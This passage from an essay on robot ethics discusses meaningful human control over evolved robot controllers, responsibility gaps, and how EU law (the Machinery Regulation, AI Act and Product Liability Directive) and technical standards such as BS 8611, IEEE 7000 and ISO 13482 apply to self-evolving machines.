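Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to prevent such gaps by design. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions for a system to be under human control, even when nobody is steering it. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and the effects it may have, and to appreciate that others may justifiably hold her responsible for them.

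Engineers can test whether an evolved robot tracks morally relevant facts by changing one and keeping everything else the same. If the woman accepts her tablet on Monday but refuses it on Tuesday, the robot should withdraw it on Tuesday. A controller selected for the number of tablets swallowed would probably fail this test. One that evolved in trials with many kinds of refusal might pass, and a separate module could catch some of the refusals it missed.

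Tracing is the harder condition for an evolved robot to meet, because the robot can behave well without anyone understanding it. The person who wrote the fitness function understands the search but may never have seen this controller. The staff who screened the robot watched it for only a few hours, and the nurse has only read the manual. Each of them knows something, but perhaps none of them knows enough. If robots exchange and vary controllers while they work, a controller that hurts somebody may have existed for only ten minutes, and no person may ever have examined it.

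Eiben and colleagues accept that people usually need some control over an outcome to be responsible for it. They hope that indirect control over the evolutionary process, through measures such as central reproduction, will be enough to allocate responsibility. This may be enough if somebody has to approve each controller before release and has the authority to refuse. The approver can't understand the weights but can understand limits that a fixed module or the motors impose, such as a top speed of 1 metre a second. The approver could fairly answer for releasing a robot within those limits, but not for any descendants released without approval.

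### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase it does not define. The phrase clearly covers a network that keeps learning after sale, but it is debatable whether it also covers one that its maker trained and then froze.

Manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee from a machine's intended evolution, as well as those present when they sell it. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and space. Even while learning, these systems must not change their own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. For software that performs safety functions, the machine must also be able to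 record data about safety decisions, which is a more limited form of the ethical black box. The manufacturer keeps this data for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

The strictest procedure applies to safety components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", and to machines that contain them. Manufacturers can't certify these alone. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated, must examine a sample design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or inspect each unit. This rule would cover a trained network that detects people and stops the robot, but an evolved controller that only plans deliveries, with a conventional scanner to stop the motors, would not by itself bring a robot under it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep machine learning out of the parts that protect people.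 Examining a sample design also suits a fixed product better than a fleet whose controllers become different from one another.

The 2024 version of the AI Act also treated an AI system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that needed outside assessment, so the same trained stop function could fall under both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation's requirements take effect first.

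The visitor can recover the hospital bill even if nobody deserves blame. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, an injured person has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective.

### Standards for ethics and for safety

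Technical standards fill in details that laws leave out, and most are voluntary. The British standard BS 8611, published in 2016 and revised in 2023, is a guide to the ethical design of robots. Charisi and colleagues note that the 2016 version sets out the issues designers should consider but doesn't prescribe ethical requirements. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international engineering body, describes a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning them into requirements, but leaves the choice of values to the standard's users. IEEE 7001, from the same year, defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, so a buyer can specify how much a robot must be able to explain.

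Other standards deal with physical safety. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively balance, which would include walking humanoids. Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on somebody.

None of these laws and standards requires an artificial conscience. The Machinery Regulation requires safety, which covers the psychological stress of working beside a machine, and the ethical standards mostly guide designers. A patient's right to refuse her tablets comes from the law on medical consent, which binds the people who use the robot to treat her. The Regulation's rules on contact, force and recording don't cover that right.
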